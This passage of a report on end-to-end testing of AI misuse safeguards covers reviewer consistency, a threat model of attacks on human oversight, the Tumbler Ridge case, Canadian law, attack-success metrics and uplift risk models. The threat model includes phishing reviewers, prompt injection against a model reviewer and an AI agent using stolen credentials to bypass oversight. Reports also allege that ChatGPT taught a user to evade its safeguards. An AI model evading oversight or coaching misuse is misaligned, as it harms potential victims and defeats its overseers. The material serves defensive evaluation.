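Chance agreement here is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

OpenAI's red teaming of ChatGPT agent shows that informed people can assess the same material very differently. Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety sent OpenAI 110 submissions that they considered unsafe and 69 that they considered safe but worth a further look. Only 16 of the 179 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. For each of those, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on manual review that its policy allowed the content. Part of the gap between the testers' and OpenAI's assessments may come from high thresholds rather than disagreement about the facts. But an expert who considers an answer dangerous and a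 reviewer who applies company policy could still reach different decisions about the same user.

Reviewers can become more consistent if they have written examples of difficult cases, or if two of them judge some cases separately and discuss the differences. For its test of ChatGPT agent's reasoning monitor, OpenAI had biology experts label the examples by hand and compare their standards. Consistent reviewers can still be wrong, however, if they follow the same bad rule.

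Appeals help a company find some of the innocent people it has punished. Nobody appeals when a reviewer wrongly dismisses a case, so the company may never learn about those mistakes unless it checks for them.

### Attacks on the review process

A person under suspicion may target anyone who can dismiss the case. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) sets out a threat model of human oversight, listing ways to defeat it and possible defences. The paper focuses on people who watch an AI system for mistakes and can intervene, but many of the threats also apply to staff who review the system's users.

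Their method comes from computer security. They first draw a diagram of the people and programs involved and the data that flows between them. They mark each point where someone on one side has more power than someone on the other, such as the boundary between users and overseers. They then consider six types of threat:

- Spoofing means acting under a false identity.
- Tampering means altering data or the way a system behaves.
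- Repudiation means doing something forbidden that the organisation cannot trace.
- Information disclosure means reading confidential data.
- Denial of service means making a system unavailable.
- Elevation of privilege means gaining powers that the attacker should not have.

Ditz and colleagues identify what each threat would damage, including four conditions for effective oversight that they take from earlier research. Overseers must understand what the system is doing, have the power to intervene, control their own actions, and intend to do the job properly.

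An attacker could steal a reviewer's login details with a phishing message and dismiss his own case, and the records would attribute the decision to the reviewer. He could also bribe or threaten the reviewer into dismissing it. If she can edit the logs, she can also hide what she did. Ditz and colleagues consider an AI agent that finds a reviewer's credentials and uses them to bypass oversight.

An attacker who intercepts data on its way to the reviewers might learn what triggers a flag and how the company decides. The attacker could also try to crash the reviewers' software or overload their network. If this worked, the reviewers would lose the information they need to understand a case, and if they work in a different place from the AI system, they might be unable to intervene.

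An attacker could flood the review queue with cases, much like the floods of network traffic that Ditz and colleagues discuss. If the attacker caused 2,000 extra flags a day, the 23 reviewers could read only 36% of all the cases at their normal pace. Ranking the cases would not help much if the attacker made the decoys look serious. Linking the accounts behind the decoys would work better, because a reviewer could then close hundreds of cases with one decision. False complaints could also fill the queue. OpenAI warns that it may act against people who submit "manifestly unfounded notices".

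A language model that performs the second review is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because it reads text that the attacker wrote, which could include an instruction to treat the case as harmless. Ditz and colleagues list prompt injection as a threat to the AI system under oversight, and it threatens a model that assists the overseers for the same reason. Human reviewers can also believe a false story, as the Defense Department official did when the GAO's investigators showed him a fake utility bill.

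Ditz and colleagues recommend encryption, intrusion detection and network controls. They also recommend training staff with simulated phishing messages, giving them a way to report threats, and requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest. A company could also require two people to agree before anyone closes a serious case, so that one bribe or stolen password would not be enough to close it.

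The threat model is theoretical. It includes no test of a real review team and does not estimate how likely each attack is or how much damage it would do. The paper recommends making such estimates for real systems and describes its list as a starting point. It also recommends red teaming that uses every method a real attacker might. An end-to-end test of a chatbot may fall short of this, because the testers would need explicit permission to phish the company's staff or offer them fake bribes.

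### How much of the review to automate

Some automation is hard to avoid because of the workload. A program can also assess a case within seconds at any time of day, which matters when an attack may be over in an hour. It does not tire, and it can apply the same written rule to every case. Closing cases automatically also helps protect privacy, because fewer employees read innocent users' conversations. Some users care strongly about this. Al-Sibai reported an angry reaction when OpenAI disclosed that it scanned conversations and might refer some to the police.

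The main argument for keeping human reviewers is that intent is often unclear from the text. OpenAI says it uses human review because automated systems may detect a worrying signal without fully understanding the intent behind it. Language models are also less reliable judges in specialised fields, as Microsoft's red team found, and reviewers need the most help in those fields. A specialist can notice that a strange series of questions matches a known research project, or that a supposed researcher does not understand her own experiment.

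A second model adds little if it shares the monitor's weaknesses. Human reviewers can make the same mistakes as the monitor, especially if they see its verdict first, but they can also ask questions that aren't in the model's instructions.

A company should automate less when a mistake would do more harm. An innocent researcher who loses one answer can rephrase her question, and a temporary pause on a risky function is easy to reverse. A permanent ban could set her work back by months, and a police report could do her much more harm. About a third of the flags from ChatGPT agent's reasoning monitor were wrong on its difficult test cases. That error rate may be acceptable for blocking answers, but it would be too high for automatic bans. A company can reasonably let programs block answers and impose short pauses, while requiring a person to approve anything severe or lasting.

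Under this arrangement, programs may still dismiss dangerous cases. In the earlier example, the second automated review closed about 804 cases a day, of which four were malicious. If staff audited a random 50 of them every day, they would find a malicious case only about once every four days, even if they recognised every one they saw. They could find more by choosing cases with serious suspected harms, but they could no longer use the sample to estimate how often the program is wrong overall. The company can measure this faster by planting test cases whose correct answers it already knows, provided that they resemble real attacks.

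## How reviewers' decisions lead to suspensions, bans and reports to the police

A reviewer who confirms a flag has to choose what to do about the user. The choice depends on how strong the evidence is and how much harm the user could do next. It should also depend on how badly a mistake would hurt the user.

### The range of actions

The table shows one way to match each action to the evidence. It is an illustration, not any company's policy.

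| Action | When it would be suitable | Evidence | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | The exchange was harmless | An ordinary explanation that fits the record | Not needed |
| Warning | A first, minor breach | One clear exchange | A reply to the warning |
| Restricted access | Repeated dual-use requests without a clear purpose | A pattern over several exchanges | Proof of a legitimate need |
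| Suspension | Possible serious misuse that the company is still investigating | Enough to make misuse a real possibility | A quick review before any ban |
| Ban | Serious or persistent misuse | The full account record, and agreement between two reviewers | A review by someone who took no part in the ban |
| Report to the police or another authority | A danger to other people | Specific reasons to think the user may act | None that can undo the report |

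OpenAI has described different thresholds for police reports depending on the type of harm. For biology, it reserved police reports in 2025 for "egregious cases". For violence, the threshold was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

These thresholds require different evidence. A reviewer can call a case egregious based on what the user has already done, but to call a risk imminent, the reviewer has to predict what the user will do. The man who wants to make a toxin has weeks of work ahead of him, so a strict rule about imminence could delay a report until he had nearly finished.

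Appeals work only if users know roughly why they were suspended or banned. A virologist who is told only that she "violated our policies" can't tell whether to send proof of her job or explain one odd question. But a detailed explanation would show someone trying to make a toxin which message got him caught. A company can compromise by naming the rule without identifying the message.

Even a good appeals process leaves many mistakes in place. In the earlier workload example, reviewers confirmed 97 cases a day, of which 77 were malicious and 20 were innocent. Suppose the company bans all 97 users, and half of the innocent ones and a quarter of the malicious ones appeal. If the people who hear the appeals judge 90% of each group correctly, they restore nine innocent accounts and about two malicious ones. Eleven innocent users remain banned, ten of them because they never appealed. A low number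 of appeals is therefore poor evidence that a company's bans are accurate.

Adversaries can also use appeals to regain access, so a simulated campaign should include an appeal. After a ban, testers could present a plausible story and forged documents, as the GAO's investigators did at the border.

An appeal can't undo a police report, because officers may already be at the user's home by the time the user learns of it. Any second opinion therefore has to come before the company sends the report.

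### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself, according to DW.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canadian ministers on 26 February. An automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human review. Reviewers found that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, but they found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral to the police.

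O'Leary does not describe the messages. OpenAI told CityNews only that it had flagged the account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities". Going by these statements, the monitor caught the account, people reviewed it, and the company enforced its rules, so the system would have received full marks on a test that counted a ban as a success.

UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw the messages as a sign of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. O'Leary's letter does not mention this debate.

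*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account by the law firm Edelson, claims that OpenAI "potentially knew about the shooting before it happened". The published evidence doesn't support that, because employees who fear that a user may become violent don't necessarily know of a plan to attack a particular school.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. Even though OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who return, it found the attacker's second account only after her name was public. It gave that account to the police too. O'Leary does not say when the attacker opened it or what she used it for.

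Other claims about the conversations remain allegations. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports on an American journalist who published some of the chats and says that ChatGPT taught the attacker to get around its safeguards. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covered another media report that the chatbot had advised her on weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If these claims are true, the model's refusals failed as well. Any exchanges after June 2025 presumably took place on an account that OpenAI had missed.

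British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, alleging that the company should have alerted the police. Families and survivors have also sued. None of these lawsuits has established legal responsibility (Bruno, 2026, *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*). The province's privacy commissioner is investigating separately. On 30 October, The Canadian Press reported that OpenAI had gone to court to contest an order for documents (*OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Until an investigator or a court publishes the records, the main account of what reviewers saw comes from OpenAI, whose decision is in dispute.

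### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI relaxed its criteria for contacting the police. The new criteria account for users who may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would now report the account it banned in June 2025.

OpenAI had begun revising the criteria with outside experts "several months" before her letter, which she wrote 16 days after the shooting, so at least some of that work preceded the attack. She does not say whether anyone applied the revised criteria to accounts that OpenAI had already banned. When a company lowers its threshold, it makes sense to reopen recent bans for violence, because those users are among the most worrying it knows about.

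OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, referrals to local helplines, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds its automated systems use. Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, said he still lacked details of the proposals, according to The Logic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

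CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* reported that another minister, Marc Miller, said OpenAI had made "an egregious human error". His description suggests that people applied the rules badly, in which case the remedy would be better training or a second opinion. OpenAI's account suggests that people followed a rule that was too strict. The changed criteria support OpenAI's account, but if a dozen employees could disagree about the case, the rule probably left them some room for judgement.

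The claim that OpenAI would report the account today is also hard to check. OpenAI made it knowing how the case had ended, and the messages will seem more alarming to anyone who rereads them with that knowledge. A better test would be to give reviewers the records of many users banned for violent content, with names and outcomes removed, and count how many users they would refer to the police under the new criteria.

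### The dispute over the threshold

The victims' families say that OpenAI knew about violent messages months before the attack and chose not to alert the police, according to Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws*. The best argument for reporting users to the police earlier is that a company sees only a small part of a user's life. CityNews reports that the attacker had also used a game on Roblox, an online gaming platform, that encouraged virtual shooting sprees, and had posted elsewhere about her interest in mass shooters. OpenAI's reviewers may have had no way to connect these signs, but police who had her name might have found any that already existed in June 2025.

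OpenAI told CityNews that it avoids over-enforcement because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and reports raise privacy concerns. The company has an interest in defending its decision, but its concern about over-enforcement is reasonable, because novelists, worried parents and angry teenagers all write about violence and most of them are not dangerous.

Privacy advocates object to the monitoring as well as to the reports. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argues that requiring companies to monitor private conversations and report them to the police would raise serious concerns about privacy and constitutional rights. It wants regulation to address chatbot design instead. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns of self-censorship. Self-censorship could be dangerous, because someone who has violent thoughts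 but no wish to act on them might stop discussing them and never hear about a helpline.

Reporting more users to the police could prevent fewer attacks if the police cannot investigate the reports properly. Suppose a company bans 10,000 users a year for violent content, and ten of them would go on to attack someone. Suppose also that the police have 2,000 hours a year for the company's reports, and are less likely to stop an attacker when they have less time for each case. If the company reported every banned user, the police would have an average of 12 minutes for each case.

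| | Strict threshold | Middle threshold | Report every ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per year | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Future attackers reported | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Other people reported | 97 | 993 | 9,990 |
| Police time per report | 20 hours | 2 hours | 12 minutes |
| Chance of stopping each reported attacker | 50% | 30% | 5% |
| Expected number of attacks prevented | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

The middle threshold prevents the most attacks here, 0.6 more a year than the strict one, but it also exposes 896 more harmless people. People who accept these numbers can still disagree about whether that is worth it. A company can also do better without moving the threshold, for example by asking a specialist to rank the reports so that the police read the worst ones first.

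Real figures would help settle the argument. Bruno, a cybersecurity expert, thinks a rule to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police, but he also objects to a private threshold that nobody can examine. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, wants legislation to start by making companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. This seems the most useful first step, but the police would also have to record how many of the companies' reports led them to a real danger.

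Bruno also warns against assuming that a report would certainly have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack. Nobody can know what officers would have found eight months earlier, or what they could lawfully have done.

### Laws that require or limit reports

Canada's main response is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026. The bill was still before a House of Commons committee on 19 November, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). Officials estimated that it could take a year to pass and that the new regulator could take another 18 months to set up, CNA reported, so the regulator would start work around the end of 2028.

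The bill would not directly order chatbot companies to report dangerous users. According to *Bill C-34* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, companies would have to publish a safety plan describing any protocol they have for alerting the police to serious risks, and disclose how often they alert them. The regulator could also issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. Administrative penalties could reach $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

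A separate clause covers users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or who talk of suicide or self-harm. As the lawyer Sookman (2026) summarises it, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. The Epoch Times article suggests that these services could include the RCMP, but in Sookman's summary the chatbot directs the user to help rather than sending the conversation to the police. The clause could give someone in distress a chance to talk to a person, but a user set on violence could close the chat.

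Canada's constitution limits how far such laws can go. Section 8 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable searches by the state. *Bill C-34* (2026), the Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill and the Charter, lists this right among those the bill engages. A bill can engage the right without violating it, because the Charter allows reasonable searches. A law requiring companies to search every conversation on behalf of the police would probably be harder to defend than one requiring them to publish their protocols.

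A second proposal, Bill C-22, concerns information that the police request themselves. According to the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), a civil-liberties group that opposes the change, the police could get subscriber details if they had reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, rather than meeting the current, higher standard of reasonable grounds to believe that one has occurred. The government could also require service providers to keep metadata, such as records of when people communicated. These powers could help officers identify the person behind a flagged account, but only after someone had given them a reason to investigate.

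Existing laws elsewhere differ on whether a provider must alert the authorities. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act allows but does not require a provider to give the authorities a user's messages if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Legislators wrote both laws for services that carry or store people's messages, so it is debatable whether they apply to conversations with a chatbot.

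### Returning users and verified access

A ban prevents the most harm when the user could not cause that harm without the model. If the toxin maker cannot get the remaining answers anywhere else, losing his account may end his project. A ban does much less to hinder someone who already has a weapon. The company also can no longer see what a banned user is doing, unless it recognises her when she opens another account.

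The Tumbler Ridge attacker used a second account without the resources of an organised group. Professional adversaries can return on a much larger scale, as the resellers did when they replaced the accounts that Anthropic banned for copying Claude's answers.

Verified access makes it harder for banned users to return. A company gives everyone the ordinary model but reserves its most sensitive help for people whose identity and work it has checked. In 2025 OpenAI was developing rules to give vetted institutions its "maximally helpful models" for work such as diagnostics and countermeasures against disease. It already does something similar for vetted researchers who use Astra.

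If the company bans an adversary after every ten sensitive answers, he needs six accounts to get 60. If anyone can open an account for $20, the six cost him $120. If each account requires a forged professional identity that costs $3,000, they cost him $18,000, more than half the budget of the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. He also has to pass the checks six times, and one failure could expose the other accounts if he reused any details.

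Verification also gives reviewers better evidence, because they can call a laboratory to ask whether a strange series of questions belongs to a real project. The laboratory has a reason to watch its own staff because they could all lose access.

These checks do not stop a dishonest employee of a genuine laboratory or someone who steals a researcher's login. They can also shut out honest people, such as independent researchers and scientists at small institutions the company has never heard of. The company therefore has to keep monitoring verified accounts and let people appeal failed checks as well as bans.

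## How an end-to-end test is scored

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The rate is easy to calculate, but it covers only the model's answers. A successful attack counts the same whether the tester loses the account an hour later or keeps using it undisturbed for a month.

### Problems with the attack success rate

Attack success rates are hard to compare even when the test covers only the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers use the term for different quantities. In one published comparison, an established attack got one attempt at each harmful request, while a new method got 392 attempts and only its best answer counted. The reported rates were 31% and 89%, respectively. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed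 98% of the time (1 − 0.99^392), so the extra attempts could explain much of the difference.

The Microsoft researchers also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model, without any jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times at a setting that makes answers more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, though with a different judge. Many of the requests were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and only one of the ten about political activities clearly called for an answer that would break OpenAI's policy.

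In an end-to-end test, the number of attempts should depend partly on the safeguards. An adversary can ask the same question 392 times only if the company lets him, so the score should count what he obtains before someone closes his account.

Mistakes by the judge also distort the rate. If α is the true success rate, the expected result is:

measured rate = true positive rate × α + false positive rate × (1 − α)

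Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two models. An automated judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet it reports a success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens if the judge catches 90% of successful attacks on the first model and counts 30% of failed attacks as successes, while on the second the figures are 76% and 16%. Automated judges also use different definitions of success, according to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), so changing the judge can change the result. Designers should write down what counts as success before the test begins and have people check the judge separately on each model.

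### What to record for each campaign

Designers need at least four results from each campaign: whether the adversary obtained useful help with causing harm, how much expert effort that took, whether and when the system detected the adversary, and whether enforcement came before or after the help. The table combines the first result with detection.

| | The company detects the adversary | The company does not detect him |
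|---|---|---|
| He obtains useful help | Late catch: the company can cut off further help, alert the authorities and fix the weakness | Silent failure: he can finish his work, and the company doesn't know it has a weakness |
| He obtains no useful help | Full defence: the company stops him and learns what he tried | Block without a catch: he can keep trying until something works |

Two companies' systems might each give useful help in 5 of 40 campaigns, an attack success rate of 12.5%. If one company detects all five adversaries and the other detects none, the second company has a much bigger problem.

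A test should count an adversary as detected only when a program or person has identified the account as a possible threat and started to deal with it. A monitor that blocks one message and discards the record prevents an answer, but that should not count as detection.

Late catches vary widely, so the record needs dates as well. Say a tester needs ten answers to complete his project. The monitor flags him on day 5, when he has three, and a reviewer bans him on day 8, when he has six. The three-day delay lets him get three more answers. If the reviewer had taken two weeks, the tester might have gotten all ten, and the result would still count as a late catch.

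Effort is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues relied on testers' own reports for the time needed to find individual jailbreaks, but estimated the total effort on their final system from usage logs divided into five-minute blocks. Testers may misremember their hours, and logs leave out time spent planning away from the keyboard, so it is best to collect both and to record the money spent and the accounts opened.

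Estimates of how long an attack takes must include the campaigns that fail. If three testers succeed after 10, 20 and 30 hours and seven are still failing after 80, the successful testers took 20 hours on average, but a typical tester in the group needs more than 80. Reporting only the 20-hour average would make the safeguards look far weaker than they are.

### Deciding whether the help was useful

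Red teams often stop as soon as the model produces something harmful. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that this doesn't show whether anyone could use the answer, or whether a search engine would have provided the same help. They recommend experiments with three conditions. In the first, people do the task with ordinary tools such as web search. In the second, other people have those tools and the AI system. In the third, the AI system does the task alone, which shows whether the people in the second condition contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer.

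They measure uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

Brown and colleagues instead take an attacker's success rate with the strong model's help and subtract the rate he can reach with a weak, unguarded model. Using a difference rather than a ratio can change which result looks more serious. If the rate rises from 1% to 5%, the ratio is 5 and the difference is 4 percentage points. If it rises from 40% to 80%, the ratio is 2 but the difference is 40 points. Among 100 people who try, that means 40 additional successes, compared with four in the first case.

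The ratio is useful for finding people who could do almost nothing without AI. When nobody succeeds without AI and someone succeeds with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that AI has made a new kind of attacker possible. In a small study, though, the unaided group might have failed by bad luck.

Few developers have the resources to run a controlled experiment for every campaign. In a study of fraud, AISI used a less demanding method, scoring guides written with law-enforcement experts. The guides cover whether a criminal could use the material directly and whether the model gathered information better than a basic web search. The study applied them to three adversary profiles: people without technical skills, people with technical skills, and organised groups. The web comparison is worth including in any campaign, because otherwise a tester can get full credit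 for obtaining information that is already easy to find.

### Measuring escalation

A company cannot tell from its ordinary records how many attackers its reviewers miss, but it can find out by planting cases with known answers. Planting them at the start, as ordinary conversations, tests the whole process. Testers can collect results much faster by putting the cases straight into the review queue, but this tests only the reviewers.

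Here is how 100 harmful campaigns might fare when testers plant them at the start:

| Stage | Campaigns remaining |
|---|---|
| Testers send the requests | 100 |
| The monitor flags the account | 86 |
| The second automated review passes the case to a person | 80 |
| The reviewer confirms the misuse | 60 |
| The company closes the account before the tester has all he needs | 45 |

The largest loss is at human review, where reviewers dismiss 20 of 80 cases, and slow enforcement loses another 15. A better monitor could catch at most 14 more cases. With only 80 cases, the reviewers' true rate of recognising misuse could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 83%, so the company shouldn't give much weight to a change of a few percentage points between tests.

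Some of the planted cases should be harmless, such as a virologist's questions that sound alarming out of context. Otherwise reviewers could get a perfect score by confirming every flag.

The average time from flag to decision can also be misleading, because it leaves out cases that are still open. If reviewers decide 80 of 100 cases within two hours and leave the other 20 open for a week, the average for completed cases is under two hours. A company should report how long its open cases have waited and how long the slowest 5% took, separately for severe and minor harms. It can then compare the delay with the adversary's pace. If the man who wants to make a toxin gets one useful answer a day, he will get five more during a five-day wait.

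Kappa shows how consistently two reviewers judge the same cases, and the planted answers show how often they agree on the wrong decision.

Automated reviewers also share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten language models as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. Together the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, which follows from a standard formula:

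effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that several judges share. Planted cases can also be used for this.

Wrongful actions against legitimate users need two measures. One is the share of the company's bans that are mistakes, which a separate team can estimate by re-examining a random sample of real bans. The other is the number of wrongful bans per 100,000 legitimate users. The share alone doesn't show how many people are harmed, because that also depends on how many the company bans. A company that bans many people can have a low share of mistakes and still harm thousands. Planted harmless cases cannot provide either number, because testers choose them to be difficult.

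### From test scores to an estimate of harm

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical. A developer may therefore have to combine results from separate tests. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues shows one way to combine them and estimate harm from the result.

Without safeguards, the hypothetical AI assistant could give novices meaningful help with causing large-scale harm. The developer therefore has to show that the safeguards keep the risk below a threshold it chose beforehand, since it can't argue that the assistant is too weak to be dangerous.

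The developer guards the assistant against misuse with trained refusals, classifiers on prompts and answers, identity checks, bans and reports to the police. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. Every 24 hours, it retrains the model and classifiers on newly discovered attacks.

The red team tries to fulfil a list of harmful requests on a version of the system with some stand-in safeguards. The most important is a time penalty in place of each ban.

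A novice in the middle of a long project may be able to use only a few answers a day, so retraining could stop a new jailbreak from working before he has used it much, but a tester with the same jailbreak could go through the entire list of requests in an afternoon. To approximate the novice's situation, the developer retrains the safeguards after 24 hours or after a tester has fulfilled three requests, whichever comes first.

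Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. One tester might have two requests fulfilled after 20 hours and five after 60, while another has none after 100. To estimate how much longer a novice would need to obtain any given number of answers, the developer adds the time penalties for bans, combines the curves and extends them beyond the end of the test.

**The uplift model.** Experts estimate how many novices attempt the harm each year (a), how much damage a successful attempt causes (D), and how long novices keep trying before they give up. They also estimate the chance of success after a given time, both without the assistant and with an unguarded version of it. The expected damage per year is:

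R = a × D × average chance of success

The average gives each length of time a weight equal to the share of novices who keep trying that long. (The paper's printed formula for the case without an assistant uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant, apparently by mistake.)

The red team's results enter the model through one equation:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number a novice makes per day with an unguarded assistant, and E(r) is the extra time he needs to get past the safeguards. A novice who makes one request a day needs 10 days to get 10 answers from an unguarded assistant. If the safeguards add two days per answer, he needs 30 days, so his chance of success after 30 days is the same as it would have been after 10 days without safeguards.

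The table shows an invented case with these delays. There are 20 attempts a year, and a successful one causes $500 million of damage. With an unguarded assistant, the chance of success is 0.2% after 10 days, 1% after 30 and 3% after 60. With a guarded assistant, it takes 30, 90 and 180 days to reach the same chances.

| Time before giving up | Share of novices | No assistant | Unguarded | Guarded |
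|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 180 days | 20% | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Average chance of success | | 0.4% | 4% | 1% |
| Expected damage per year | | $40 million | $400 million | $100 million |

The risk estimate is the uplift, which is the expected damage with the assistant minus the damage that would happen anyway. The uplift is $360 million a year without safeguards and $60 million with them. If the developer's threshold is $80 million, the developer may release the assistant with its safeguards.

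Clymer and colleagues also simulated what would happen if someone released a universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because novices who began to use the jailbreak still had weeks of work left. They therefore consider their one-month deadline for fixing the safeguards short enough.

### Testing the model's assumptions

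Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but believe a developer can choose inputs that keep the estimate conservative. Some assumptions are easier to compensate for in this way than others.

The model uses a fixed number of attempts, but more people may try a crime if an assistant makes it look feasible. If attempts in the example rose from 20 to 30 a year, the damage with the guarded assistant would be $150 million and the uplift would be $110 million, well above the threshold. The developer could assume a higher number of attempts to be safe, but it can't work out how much higher from the red team's results.

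The model also assumes that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models AI's effect on four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Across nine types of cyberattack, all four contributed to the increase in risk, and none was the main contributor. These results are modelled, not observed, but they suggest that a model based on time alone would miss a substantial part of the risk from cyberattacks.

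Another assumption is that novices make the same requests in the same order whether or not the assistant has safeguards. In practice, a novice who meets a refusal may look the answer up in a textbook or ask another model. If he finds it in an hour, the safeguards have delayed him by much less than the two days in the example. The developer could account for this by letting testers use those sources too, and recording how long the quickest route to each answer takes.

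The attempts are also assumed to be independent. Dependence alone wouldn't change the expected damage, but if one novice shared a jailbreak with the others, everyone's chance of success would rise. Sharing would also concentrate the damage, so several years with little of it might precede a very bad one.

The shape of the red team's curve can matter as much as the total time. In the example, getting 20 answers takes an adversary 40 extra days, at two days each. If he instead spent those 40 days finding a universal jailbreak, the first 20 answers would still take 40 extra days in total, but later ones would add none. The uplift would then rise from $60 million to about $190 million, assuming the unguarded chance of success grows evenly between the points in the example. A red team that stopped after 20 answers could not distinguish these two cases, so extending the curve beyond that point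 is one of the weakest steps in the argument.

The experts' estimates are uncertain too. In the method that Murray and colleagues used, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts give a best guess and a range, and discuss their answers as a group. In the cyber study, nine experts estimated the inputs for one type of attack in two rounds. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, and the spread grew as the AI capabilities they considered became more advanced. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

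Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and warn that a developer who makes every input cautious may end up "crying wolf" and restrict a product for no good reason. The model still seems useful for comparing safeguards, since many uncertain inputs affect the estimates for both safeguards. In the example, doubling the damage per attack doubles every estimate but doesn't change which safeguard is better, though it could put the assistant over the threshold.

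### What a test with no successes shows

A red team may finish without a single success. If the true chance of success in each campaign is p, the chance that 30 independent campaigns all fail is (1 − p)^30. The highest value of p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

If 30 attack campaigns in a row fail, the results are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a system that nearly one campaign in ten would beat. Dividing 3 by the number of campaigns gives a quick approximation of this upper limit, here 10%.

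| Campaigns without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single success in 30 campaigns would raise the limit to about 15%. Each month-long campaign needs skilled people, so a developer is unlikely to run 299 of them. With a test of realistic size, the developer can show that its safeguards make an attack difficult, but not that success is extremely rare.

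The campaigns also have to be independent. If three testers run ten campaigns each and always use their favourite methods, the 30 results may contain little more information than three. In the extreme case, where each tester always gets the same result, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. Counting individual requests instead of campaigns can overstate the sample size even more, because hundreds of requests may all depend on one jailbreak.

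Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that uplift studies have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. Missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, whereas in most behavioural research the false alarm is the more serious error. They also object to treating a statistically insignificant difference as evidence of safety, since a study with too few participants will usually produce that result.

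### Safeguards that fail together

When a developer tests safeguards separately, it is tempting to multiply their failure rates. If layer i lets an attack through with probability m_i, the chance that an attack passes every layer is:

m_1 × m_2 × … × m_n

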